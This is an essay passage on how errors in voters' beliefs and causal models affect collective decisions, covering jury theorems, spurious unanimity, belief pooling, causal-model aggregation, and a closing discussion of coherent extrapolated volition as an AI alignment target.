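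In a well-known example of successful averaging, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox at a cattle fair in 1906, and Francis Galton found that the middle guess was within 1 per cent of the truth. People could guess too high as easily as too low, so their errors could cancel out. They could also see the ox, whereas voters rarely get to look at a budget directly.

### Mistakes about causes

Most people can share a wrong causal model even if nobody spreads it. In the experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues, nobody tried to mislead the students about the tax, yet their forecasts were wrong in the same direction on average. Everyone can see the direct cost of a policy, but its equilibrium effects are harder to work out, so people who stop thinking early tend to consider only the direct cost.

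People also draw the same wrong lesson from the same events. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) gives the example of a voter who sees interest rates and prices rise together and blames the central bank for the inflation it is trying to fight. Central banks tend to raise rates when they expect inflation, so everyone sees this pattern and can misread it in the same way. Most households expect a rate rise to increase inflation, while most experts expect it to reduce it. Surveying more households would do little to cancel this error, because they have all lived through the same events.

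Caplan, who uses economists' views as his benchmark, thinks systematic errors affect most economic policy. He sorts them into four biases: people underestimate the benefits of markets, underestimate the benefits of dealing with foreigners, mistake employment for prosperity, and think the economy is doing worse than it is. If voters misjudged import tariffs at random, those who voted for tariffs but would dislike their effects would roughly balance those who made the opposite mistake. Caplan argues that the first group is much larger, so voters get more protection from imports than they would want if they understood its effects.

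Elmendorf and colleagues found that people hold their beliefs about housing weakly and often change their answers, but these changes can cancel out and still leave a majority that is wrong. Suppose everyone has a 35 per cent chance of saying that more homes would lower prices each time they are asked. Individual answers will vary, but a large poll will come out near 35 per cent every time, with a stable majority giving the wrong answer. Page and Shapiro regarded the stability of collective opinion as a sign that it means something. Stability does show that public opinion is more than noise, but it doesn't show that the opinion is correct, because a shared error would be just as stable.

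### Mistakes from limited deliberation

Some lapses of thought are nearly random. A tired voter may tick the wrong box or answer the same question differently on Monday and Friday, and such errors are about as likely to help one side as the other.

Patient C's lapse is different because forgetting the side effects of antibiotics always makes the drug look better. The errors of a thousand patients like C therefore wouldn't cancel one another. They could be balanced only by patients who forget that the drug might cure them, and few people considering a drug forget that. Lapses of attention cancel only if people overlook an option's drawbacks about as often as its benefits. This seems unlikely for policies such as the tax in the students' game, where the cost is obvious and the benefit is indirect.

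People who haven't thought much about a question may also respond to its framing. American surveys have long found much more support for spending on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare". Everyone in a given survey sees the same wording, so its effect doesn't cancel out in a larger sample. A default has a similar effect if people who can't decide mostly leave it in place.

The order of names on a ballot has a small effect of this kind. Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick (1998) studied 118 races in Ohio in 1992 and found that order mattered in about half of them, nearly always to the benefit of the candidate listed first, who gained 2.5 percentage points on average. Ohio rotated the order from precinct to precinct, so each candidate was listed first in some of them. This didn't make individual voters more careful, but it made their errors largely cancel. Pollsters can similarly give different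 wordings of a question to random parts of the sample, although averaging two slanted wordings gives a neutral result only if the slants are equal and opposite.

### Why more voters stop helping

A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another's votes, but it doesn't make their errors independent, because people who have read the same newspaper or misread the same pattern in the economy tend to be right or wrong together. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) proved a jury theorem that allows for this dependence and concluded that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups".

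The version of the jury theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry treats votes as independent once we hold fixed everything that influences several voters at once, such as the evidence they share. It allows for voters doing worse than chance, as they may when the shared evidence is misleading. It assumes only that they are, say, 60 per cent accurate at least as often as they are 40 per cent accurate, and likewise for every other pair of accuracies equally far above and below 50 per cent.

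Suppose the shared evidence is sound 80 per cent of the time and misleading the other 20 per cent. Each voter is right 60 per cent of the time when the evidence is sound and 40 per cent of the time when it is misleading, so a single voter is right 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56 per cent of the time overall. The table compares majorities of these voters with majorities of fully independent voters who are also right 56 per cent of the time.

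| Number of voters | Majority right, independent voters | Majority right, voters who share evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 11 | 66% | 65% |
| 101 | 89% | 79% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | 80% |
| 1,000,001 | Almost 100% | 80% |

When voters share evidence, the first hundred make the majority much more accurate and the next million hardly help. The private errors cancel, but the majority is still wrong the one time in five when the evidence misleads nearly everyone. In general, as the electorate grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches the probability that the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way. If the evidence were sound only two times in five, a single voter would be right 48 per cent of the time and a huge electorate only 40 per cent, so adding voters would make the majority less accurate. Many causal errors may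 be like this, since most people's first intuition is wrong.

A shared influence can make the majority wrong even if it reaches few people. In a classic model, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise decides independently. If independent voters are right 55 per cent of the time and one voter in ten copies the leader, only 0.9 × 55 = 49.5 per cent of votes are correct when the leader is wrong. In a very large electorate, the majority is then right only when the leader is right. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) points out that an advertising campaign can have the same effect as the leader.

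Shared evidence changes which corrections are worth making. Under Condorcet's assumptions, there is little reason to educate millions of voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time, because the majority is already almost certain to be right. If voters share evidence, education and discussion matter more, as Dietrich and Spiekermann emphasise, but only some kinds help. In the example, raising voters' accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent when the evidence is sound would not improve a large electorate's chance of choosing correctly. That chance would rise only if the evidence were misleading less often, or if people learned to recognise when it was misleading.

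Discussion can make a group's judgement better or worse. It gives people evidence they would otherwise have missed, but it also gives them more evidence in common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, discussion can usually be expected to improve judgement, though groups sometimes share misleading evidence or follow a bad leader.

### What a mistake costs a voter

A shopper who mistakenly pays $4.30 extra for Bayer aspirin loses that money, and can save it next time by learning what is in the tablets. A voter's mistake usually costs the voter nothing, because the result would have been the same anyway. In a vote with 1,000 other people, yours matters only if they split exactly 500 to 500. If each of them is as likely to vote yes as no, the chance of a tie is about 2.5 per cent. If each has a 55 per cent chance of voting yes, it is about one in 6,000, and voting correctly is worth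 less than 2p to you even if the wrong result would cost you £100.

The economist Anthony Downs concluded in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that it makes sense for most voters to learn very little about politics, a choice now called rational ignorance. Miller adds that a larger electorate discourages each voter from learning but, by Condorcet's argument, also reduces each voter's need to learn. If ignorant voters simply guessed, rational ignorance would do little harm.

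Caplan's theory of rational irrationality is more pessimistic. He argues that people enjoy holding certain beliefs, and indulge them more when they lose less by doing so. In his example, 1,000 Robinson Crusoes vote on whether to ban 1,000 islanders from farming. The Crusoes like to think that only Europeans understand agriculture. The ban would cost each Crusoe $1,000, but one vote has only a 0.1 per cent chance of deciding the outcome, so the expected cost of voting for the ban is $1. If 501 of them think the belief is worth at least $1, the ban passes and the Crusoes lose $1 million between them.

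This biases the result only if most people enjoy the *same* belief. If half the Crusoes were proud of their farming and the other half of their open-mindedness, their errors might cancel. Caplan thinks they often don't in practice. He notes that the nineteenth-century economist Frédéric Bastiat attacked dozens of popular fallacies in favour of protectionism and none in favour of free trade, because bad arguments for free trade existed but hardly any were popular.

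People share some errors even when being wrong loses them money, so a lack of personal consequences can't fully explain shared errors. Dal Bó and colleagues paid students for accurate forecasts, and the forecasts were still wrong. Many shoppers also keep buying Bayer aspirin with their own money instead of the cheaper store brand. The prospect of losing money gives people a reason to check a belief only if they suspect it might be wrong.

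### Competition and cues

Some economists doubt that large errors could last. Gary Becker, in a passage Caplan quotes, finds it hard to believe that most voters are systematically fooled about long-standing policies such as tariffs. He thinks they may overestimate the harm from some policies and underestimate it from others, but are right on average. Long experience should correct some mistakes, but voters never see how the same decades would have gone without the tariff, just as Patient B never sees how the same cold would have gone without antibiotics.

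Donald Wittman developed the optimistic case in *The Myth of Democratic Failure* (1995). He argues that biased information need not produce biased beliefs, because people discount what interested parties tell them. They expect a defence ministry, for example, to exaggerate the need for weapons. He also argues that competition corrects errors, since a candidate can win votes by exposing a rival's bad policy, and parties have reputations to protect.

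Discounting propaganda works well when voters know its source. It helps less against a mistaken intuition, because there is no interested party to distrust. Competition between politicians also does less to correct mistaken intuitions. Caplan points out that it takes hours of patient teaching to persuade students of the benefits of trade, and that many go back to their old views after the exam. A politician with 30 seconds of airtime will usually do better to promise what voters already want.

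In a comment on Econlib, a reader who sides with Wittman against Caplan argues that economists are an odd standard because they disagree about much of their own subject. That is fair on questions where economists are divided. The reader adds that nearly all of the world's richest countries are democracies. This is a reason to prefer democracies to dictatorships, but it doesn't show that voters' errors cancel. A rich country could still have housing or trade policies that its citizens would reject if they understood them.

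Samuel Popkin's *The Reasoning Voter* (1991) offers a different defence, low-information rationality, in which voters rely on cues such as party labels and endorsements. In 1988, Californians voted on five long, technical and competing measures to reform car insurance. Arthur Lupia found that voters who knew little about the measures, but knew which ones the insurance industry supported, voted much like well-informed voters.

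Like the opinion leader in the jury model, a cue that many people follow makes individual voters more accurate but also makes their errors more correlated. The information effects that Bartels and Althaus estimated are large enough to suggest that cues don't fully replace knowledge. People also need a causal model to work out what a cue implies. Drivers in California could reasonably assume that what was good for insurers was bad for them. Tenants who hear that developers support a plan for new flats may reason the same way and oppose it, even though the flats would lower their rents.

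## Combining preferences that rest on different beliefs

If everyone affected by a decision wants the same thing, there may seem to be nothing left to combine. But people sometimes agree on what to do only because they disagree about the facts. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn. One will win and the other will die, though either can still back out. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing at −5. A gentleman who puts his own chance of winning at p therefore values the duel at

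p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5,

and wants to fight if p is above 5/6, or about 83 per cent. Both men are 85 per cent sure of winning, so both expect +0.10 and want to fight. If both thought the chances were even, each would expect −2 and go home. No belief that they could share would make both of them want the duel, because their chances of winning would then add up to 100 per cent, and each man needs more than 83.

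Under the Pareto principle, society should prefer one option to another if everyone does, so it should prefer the duel. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement is no reason to approve of the duel, not that society ought to prevent it.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes a poor, traditional country that could have a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour at no cost. Some citizens expect the bridge to bring in so many goods and people that the old way of life will disappear, and they look forward to this. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but at least one group is wrong about what it will do.

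Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. He argues that society needs a reason to prefer one option to another, and that people's bare preferences don't supply one. The reasons behind those preferences might, but here they conflict, and the Pareto principle offers no way to choose between them. This can happen even when everyone is careful and rational. Mongin shows that if two people have different beliefs and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, they will agree for opposite reasons about infinitely many options.

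Mongin extends the argument to people who agree on all the facts. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor better off. A group of cynics wants only the first result and a group of sentimentalists wants only the second, but each group thinks the result it wants outweighs the other. Mongin says that this agreement carries no weight either. This is less convincing, because both groups know what they are getting and prefer it to what they have, as in any ordinary compromise. Further information would not change anyone's mind, whereas in the duel and the original bridge story, learning the truth would end the agreement.

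### Why no rule can respect every agreement

Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if everyone accepts the same probabilities, a rational society that respects unanimous indifference must value outcomes by a weighted sum of its members' values. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995) showed that no similar result holds when people differ in both beliefs and values. Suppose each person chooses whatever has the highest expected value by their own probabilities, and society must do the same with a single set of probabilities and values. If society also follows the Pareto principle, it has to copy one person's beliefs or one person's values. Under a stronger version of the principle, which lets one person's preference decide when everyone else is indifferent, no rule meets all these conditions.

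A simplified version of the duel shows why. Offer the first gentleman a bet worth 1 to him if he is the better shot and −2 if he isn't, with no effect on the second gentleman. He is 85 per cent sure that he is the better shot, so he expects 0.85 − 0.30 = +0.55 and wants the bet. The second gentleman doesn't care, so under the strong principle society should favour it. Let q be society's own probability that the first gentleman is the better shot. If society gives his interests any weight, it can favour the bet only if

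q − 2(1 − q) > 0,

which means that q is above 2/3. Now offer the second gentleman the same bet on himself. Society should favour this one too, but that requires q to be below 1/3. No value of q will do for both bets, so society has to give one man's interests no weight, which makes the other a dictator. Taken together, the bets amount to a small duel. One man will gain 1 and the other will lose 2, and both want to go ahead.

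Given this result, most writers on the subject would rather give up the Pareto principle than accept an irrational society. Mongin points out that his objection to spurious unanimity leads to the same conclusion without assuming that a society must be rational in the way a person is.

### Pooling beliefs and values separately

Gilboa and colleagues keep a restricted Pareto principle, which applies only to options whose possible outcomes have probabilities that everyone agrees on. They proved that a society satisfies it exactly when its probabilities and its values are each a weighted combination of its members':

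P = w₁P₁ + … + wₙPₙ and U = v₁U₁ + … + vₙUₙ.

The weights w on beliefs add up to 1 and may differ from the weights v on values. Surprisingly, the principle concerns only options whose probabilities are undisputed, yet it also determines how society should treat the rest. With equal weights, society assigns each gentleman an even chance of winning and values either man's victory at (1 − 5)/2 = −2, so it opposes the duel.

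Pooling can overturn agreement in less dramatic cases too. Metschl's *Agents in Discord* adapts an example by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa in which Alice and Bob choose between options x and y without knowing whether state 1 or state 2 will occur.

| | Chance of state 1 | Value of x in states 1 and 2 | Value of y in states 1 and 2 | Expected value of x | Expected value of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
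| Alice | 20% | 10, 3 | 1, 6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Bob | 70% | 2, 9 | 9, 2 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Average | 45% | 6, 6 | 5, 4 | 6.0 | 4.45 |

Alice and Bob both prefer y, but x scores higher on the averages. There is a good case for choosing x here, because it gives them more in total whichever state occurs. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed respecting agreement only when it is robust, meaning that each person would keep their preference if they adopted anyone else's probabilities. Alice and Bob's agreement fails this test, because each would switch to x if they had the other's beliefs.

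Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014), in *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty*, consider applying the Pareto principle where people's values agree, whatever their beliefs. This excludes the duel but allows a different kind of mistake. Patients A, B and C have the same values and all want antibiotics, so under the restricted principle they should get the drug. Averaging their beliefs doesn't help either, because an average of mistaken beliefs may still be mistaken. They put the chance that the drug will cure them at 80, 62 and 5 per cent, an average of 49 per cent, which makes the drug look worth +2.9 when it is actually worth −1.5.

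Averaging beliefs can lose information even when each belief is accurate. In Mongin's example, two people each draw a ball from an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, and see only their own ball. Suppose a tenth of the balls are white and each person puts the ball back after drawing. An observer asks both people how likely they are to have drawn an even number of white balls between them. Someone who has drawn a white ball will answer 10 per cent, because the number is even only if the other person's ball is also white. If both answer 10 per cent, so is the average, but the observer can work out that both balls were white and the number is certainly even. The two people could have reached the same conclusion by telling each other what they had seen.

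Agreement on a probability can itself be spurious. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) imagines people who all want Britain to stay in the European Union because they think leaving would harm the economy. Some believe this because they think government advisers said it would and are truthful, while others think the advisers denied this and are mistaken. The restricted principle of Gilboa and colleagues would respect this agreement, even though hearing what the advisers said would change some people's minds.

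Another approach is to take only the values from the people affected. Mongin describes an "ex post school" of economists who do this and leave society to form its own probabilities, and he complains that they don't explain how. The complaint is fair for a general theory of social choice, but many practical cases have an obvious source of probabilities, such as clinical trials for the patients' antibiotics. In those cases, the approach closely resembles Bernheim's proposal about direct and indirect judgements.

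### Sharing the same doubts

Often the best evidence gives only a range of probabilities. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, show that people who accept the same range can still agree spuriously. In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. Depending on international events, the reform will be worth +30 to Ann and −70 to Bob, or the reverse. Both think the chance of events favouring Ann could be anything from 20 to 80 per cent, and each will call one policy at least as good as another only if this holds at every probability in that range.

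Ann's and Bob's expected values from the reform each range from −50 to +10, depending on the probabilities used, so neither will judge that the status quo is at least as good. Ann's expected value is positive near the top of the probability range, and Bob's is positive near the bottom. The average of their values is −20 however events turn out, so a society that weighs them equally should prefer the status quo at every probability. But if society must withhold any judgement that everyone withholds, it can't judge that the status quo is at least as good.

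Kurata and Nakamura prove that this rule about withheld judgements generally gives somebody's values no weight in society's decisions, unless the range narrows to a single probability that everyone accepts. To avoid this, they apply the rule only when people have the same values over the outcomes at stake. Sharing all the available evidence therefore does not make every agreement meaningful, which matters for policies on which experts can offer only a range of probabilities.

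### Voting on reasons

To avoid agreeing on a conclusion for conflicting reasons, a group could vote on the reasons and then draw the conclusion from the reasons it accepts. This method has its own problem, the discursive dilemma. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, illustrate it with three experts making predictions about the year 2050, where one of the premises is causal.

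| | Greenhouse gases will exceed 650 parts per million | If they do, the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free | The Arctic Ocean will be ice-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Expert 2 rejects the conclusion because of a causal model, and Expert 3 rejects it because of a belief about how much gas there will be. If new measurements convinced everyone that the gases will pass the threshold, Expert 2 would still reject the conclusion, but Expert 3 would accept it and the majority would become consistent.

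Numbers can be inconsistent in the same way. In another of Dietrich and List's examples, three economists forecast a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each economist's first two figures multiply to give the third, but the medians don't, and neither do the averages. The median forecasts of €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers imply a total of €2,756 billion, while the median forecast of the total is €2,900 billion.

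Voting on reasons can even overturn a unanimous conclusion. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, describes three judges who should award damages only if the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent, and caused harm by being negligent. Each judge thinks a different condition fails, so all three would refuse damages. But each condition has a two-to-one majority, so a court that votes on the conditions separately will award damages.

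In the court this looks like a defect, but it is just what the three patients need.

| | Is the cold probably bacterial? | Do antibiotics cure most viruses? | Can we ignore the side effects? | Should we take the drug? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Patient B | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Patient C | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | No | Yes |

The patients vote 3–0 for the drug, although two of the three are right about each reason. If they used their median estimates (a 5 per cent chance of bacteria, no effect on viruses, and side effects worth −2), they would value the drug at −1.5. Voting on each reason works here because only one patient makes each error. It would fail if two of them shared Patient B's causal model, which is common.

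Nehring thinks a unanimous conclusion should usually stand when a group's members share a self-interest in the result, but not when they share responsibility for a decision about someone else, as judges do. The patients are a difficult case for this distinction, because only their own health is at stake, yet their unanimous choice makes them all worse off. Whether the group knows more about the reasons than about the conclusion seems more relevant. The court could avoid the conflict by requiring more than two thirds of the judges to accept each condition. But Nehring proved that for many decisions with five or more premises, every method of voting on the premises separately can overturn a unanimous conclusion, unless one person decides everything.

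### Combining causal models

A causal model contains many connected claims, so it is especially hard to combine by voting. Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, imagine an aid agency that consults three experts about the risk of famine:

- Expert 1 thinks that poor crops cause famine, which causes political conflict.
- Expert 2 thinks that famine causes conflict, which causes poor crops.
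- Expert 3 thinks that conflict causes poor crops, which cause famine.

Two of the three experts accept each of these links, so the majority view is that poor crops cause famine, famine causes conflict, and conflict causes poor crops. None of the experts believes in this cycle, and standard causal models don't allow one. Majority preferences among three options can form a cycle in the same way, but here the cycle consists of causal beliefs.

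Bradley and colleagues prove that the problem doesn't depend on simple majorities. With three or more variables, no method can accept every possible set of expert models, always avoid circles, decide each link only by what experts think of that link, treat "yes" and "no" alike, and give no expert complete control. A group has to give up at least one of these requirements. Several ways of doing so are reasonable:

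- If the experts agree on the order in which things happen, and that causes come before effects, circles can't arise. Low rainfall in spring may cause a famine in winter, but the winter's famine can't have caused the spring's drought.
- If the experts can stand in a line so that supporters and opponents of each link are on opposite sides, majority voting also works. This resembles the condition of single-peaked preferences.
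- A high enough threshold rules out circles. With four variables, more than three quarters of the experts have to accept each link. The drawback is that few links may pass.
- The group can settle the links one at a time and reject any that would complete a circle, but then whoever sets the order can influence the result.

Voting on links can also reject a belief that everyone holds. Suppose all the experts think that drought leads to famine, but a third think it does so through crop failure, a third through food prices and a third through conflict. No link has a majority, so the group would conclude that drought has no effect on famine.

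Averaging experts' probabilities can imply a connection between events that none of the experts believes in. Suppose two experts agree that drought and political instability are unrelated. One gives each event a 20 per cent chance, and therefore a 4 per cent chance of both happening. The other gives each a 60 per cent chance, and therefore a 36 per cent chance of both. The averages are 40 per cent for each event and 20 per cent for both. But two unrelated events with a 40 per cent chance each would both happen only 16 per cent of the time, so the averages imply that drought and instability are connected. Bradley and colleagues therefore recommend settling the causal links first and then estimating probabilities consistent with them.

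Other researchers try to keep more of each expert's model intact. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020) gives a method for merging models that agree on at least some parts, and treats an expert torn between several models as several experts, each with less weight. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) warns that making experts commit to whole models may discard information about how unsure they are, and describes a way to pool their answers about pairs of variables instead. These methods might help an agency with a few competent advisers, but they seem less useful for public opinion on housing, where most people make the same mistake.

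### Correcting first or combining first

To find a group's informed preference, one can correct each person's beliefs and then combine the results, or combine first and then correct the group's view. Dietrich examines a version of the duel in which the order matters. The second man is now reckless and doesn't mind dying, so he values losing at 0 and winning at 1. The first man still values losing at −5 and winning at 1. With equal weights, society values a win for the first man at +0.5 and a win for the second at −2.

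The first gentleman wins if he is stronger, and the second wins if he is stronger or has a better weapon. The first man thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that he is stronger, a 5 per cent chance that the second man is stronger and a 10 per cent chance that the second man has a better weapon. The second man gives these possibilities probabilities of 15, 15 and 70 per cent, in the same order. Both then learn that the second man has no better weapon.

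| Method | Chance that the first man wins | Society's value for the duel |
|---|---|---|
| Average the beliefs, then correct the average | 83% | +0.08 |
| Correct each man's beliefs, then average | 72% | −0.19 |
| Pool geometrically, in either order | 80% | +0.01 |

In the first row, the averages are 50, 10 and 40 per cent, and ruling out the better weapon leaves odds of 50 to 10, or about 83 per cent. In the second row, the men separately reach 94 and 50 per cent, which average 72 per cent. Society supports the duel in one case and opposes it in the other, even though the same people have learned the same fact.

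Geometric pooling removes the difference. For each possibility s, it multiplies people's probabilities together, raised to the power of their weights:

P(s) ∝ P₁(s)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(s)^wₙ,

and then scales the results to add up to 1. Dietrich proved that if there are at least three possibilities, this is the only continuous way of pooling beliefs that gives the same result in either order and respects agreement among people who share all their beliefs. Values are still added up in the ordinary way. One cost is that anyone with a positive weight can veto a possibility by giving it a probability of zero, so a single overconfident person can do a lot of damage. The result can also change if someone divides the possibilities more finely.

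The choice of method matters less the more fully people's beliefs are corrected. If both gentlemen learned how the duel would end, every method in the table would give that outcome a probability of 1. If everyone's values stay fixed, it makes no difference whether we add up people's values and then apply the correct probabilities, or work out each person's corrected preference and then add those up. A council considering a driving charge could therefore ask residents how much they mind traffic and higher costs, and ask engineers what the charge would do, without having to work out what each resident would prefer with an engineer's knowledge.

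That shortcut fails if the council has only a record of votes, without the reasons for them. It also fails if information changes what people want for its own sake, as in Griffin's example of caviar, because the values collected at the start will no longer be the right ones. Only the slower method of correcting each person first can allow for this change.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the most ambitious version of correcting preferences before combining them. He suggested coherent extrapolated volition as the goal for an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. The AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. It should then act on the wishes that cohere, and hold back where they conflict. The correction is partly collective, because Yudkowsky also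 asks what we would want if we "had grown up farther together".

The proposal depends on how far idealised people would converge, and there is some reason to expect them to converge on facts. Metschl discusses Harsanyi's view that rational people differ in their beliefs only because they have different information. In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same probabilities, and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, their estimates must be equal. But people who start with different probabilities may need a great deal of shared evidence before they agree. An AI that could supply this evidence would remove much of the difficulty, although Metschl observes that real decisions often can't wait.

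Convergence on values is more doubtful. Michael Smith expected fully rational people to converge, but a follower of Hume would see no reason to expect this. One person's reflections may also reach different conclusions depending on where they start, as with someone who has circular preferences about desserts. If so, that person has no single idealised wish to compare with anyone else's. Deliberative polls offer a little evidence. The one in Dallas left Republicans and Democrats far apart on a Green New Deal. A weekend of deliberation is very far from ideal conditions, so this shows only that the first steps towards those conditions don't remove every disagreement.

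A defender can reply that the proposal needs agreement only on some important matters. Almost everyone would presumably still want to avoid a war that killed most of humanity. The less people converge, though, the less the AI would do, and someone has to decide how much agreement is enough. The theorems above don't settle this, since they leave open how much weight each person should get.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, would rely less on people's preferences, even idealised ones. They argue that developers should train AI to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let it adapt to different values only within those limits. They agree with Yudkowsky that present preferences are the wrong target, but object that his proposal requires solving the whole problem of extrapolation first, whereas we can already test accuracy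 and competence, which any extrapolation would need.

This is a good argument for correcting beliefs and causal models before anything else. It is weaker for honesty and lawfulness, which are partly questions of value. Kazeev and Phan accept that idealised people might approve of some well-meant lies, but would still have the AI refuse to tell them. They also treat growth versus conservation and individual versus community as legitimate trade-offs, which their limits don't settle. An AI that has to make one choice for everybody would still need a way to combine people's values.

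### What would survive perfect information

More information can make people disagree. The two gentlemen of the original duel would agree not to fight if both thought the chances were even. If they then learned for certain who would win, the winner would want the duel and the loser would not. Their ideal preferences therefore conflict even though their informed preferences agree. Home insurance depends on the same kind of ignorance. Neighbours will share the risk of fire while nobody knows whose house will burn, but if they all knew, those whose houses were safe would have no selfish reason to contribute.

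Perfect information can end an agreement or leave it intact, depending on what the truth is. Danan and colleagues describe a country that could install an expensive system to protect its fish. If the sea warms by 3 degrees or more, predators will wipe out the unprotected stocks, but with less warming the system will only reduce the catch. The fishing industry expects at least 4 degrees and wants the system. The technology industry expects 2 degrees but also wants the system, because it would build it. Both would still want it if they learned that the sea would warm by 4 degrees. If they learned that it would warm by 2, the fishing industry would oppose the system, and the remaining dispute would be about who gains and who loses.

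Disagreements about causes would also disappear if the information covered what would happen under each option. Opponents of a driving charge who think it won't reduce traffic would either support it or turn out to have another objection. Those who value cheap driving more than quiet streets would still oppose it. Majority cycles could also remain, because three fully informed groups can rank three options in such a way that each option loses to another by majority vote.

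Some of the remaining disagreements don't need a collective answer. After a doctor corrects their mistaken beliefs, Patients A, B and C decline antibiotics, but Patient D, who hardly minds the side effects, still wants them. If D's choice affected only D, the doctor could write the prescription. But each course of antibiotics also helps resistant bacteria spread, so someone has to weigh D's small expected benefit against the risk to other people.
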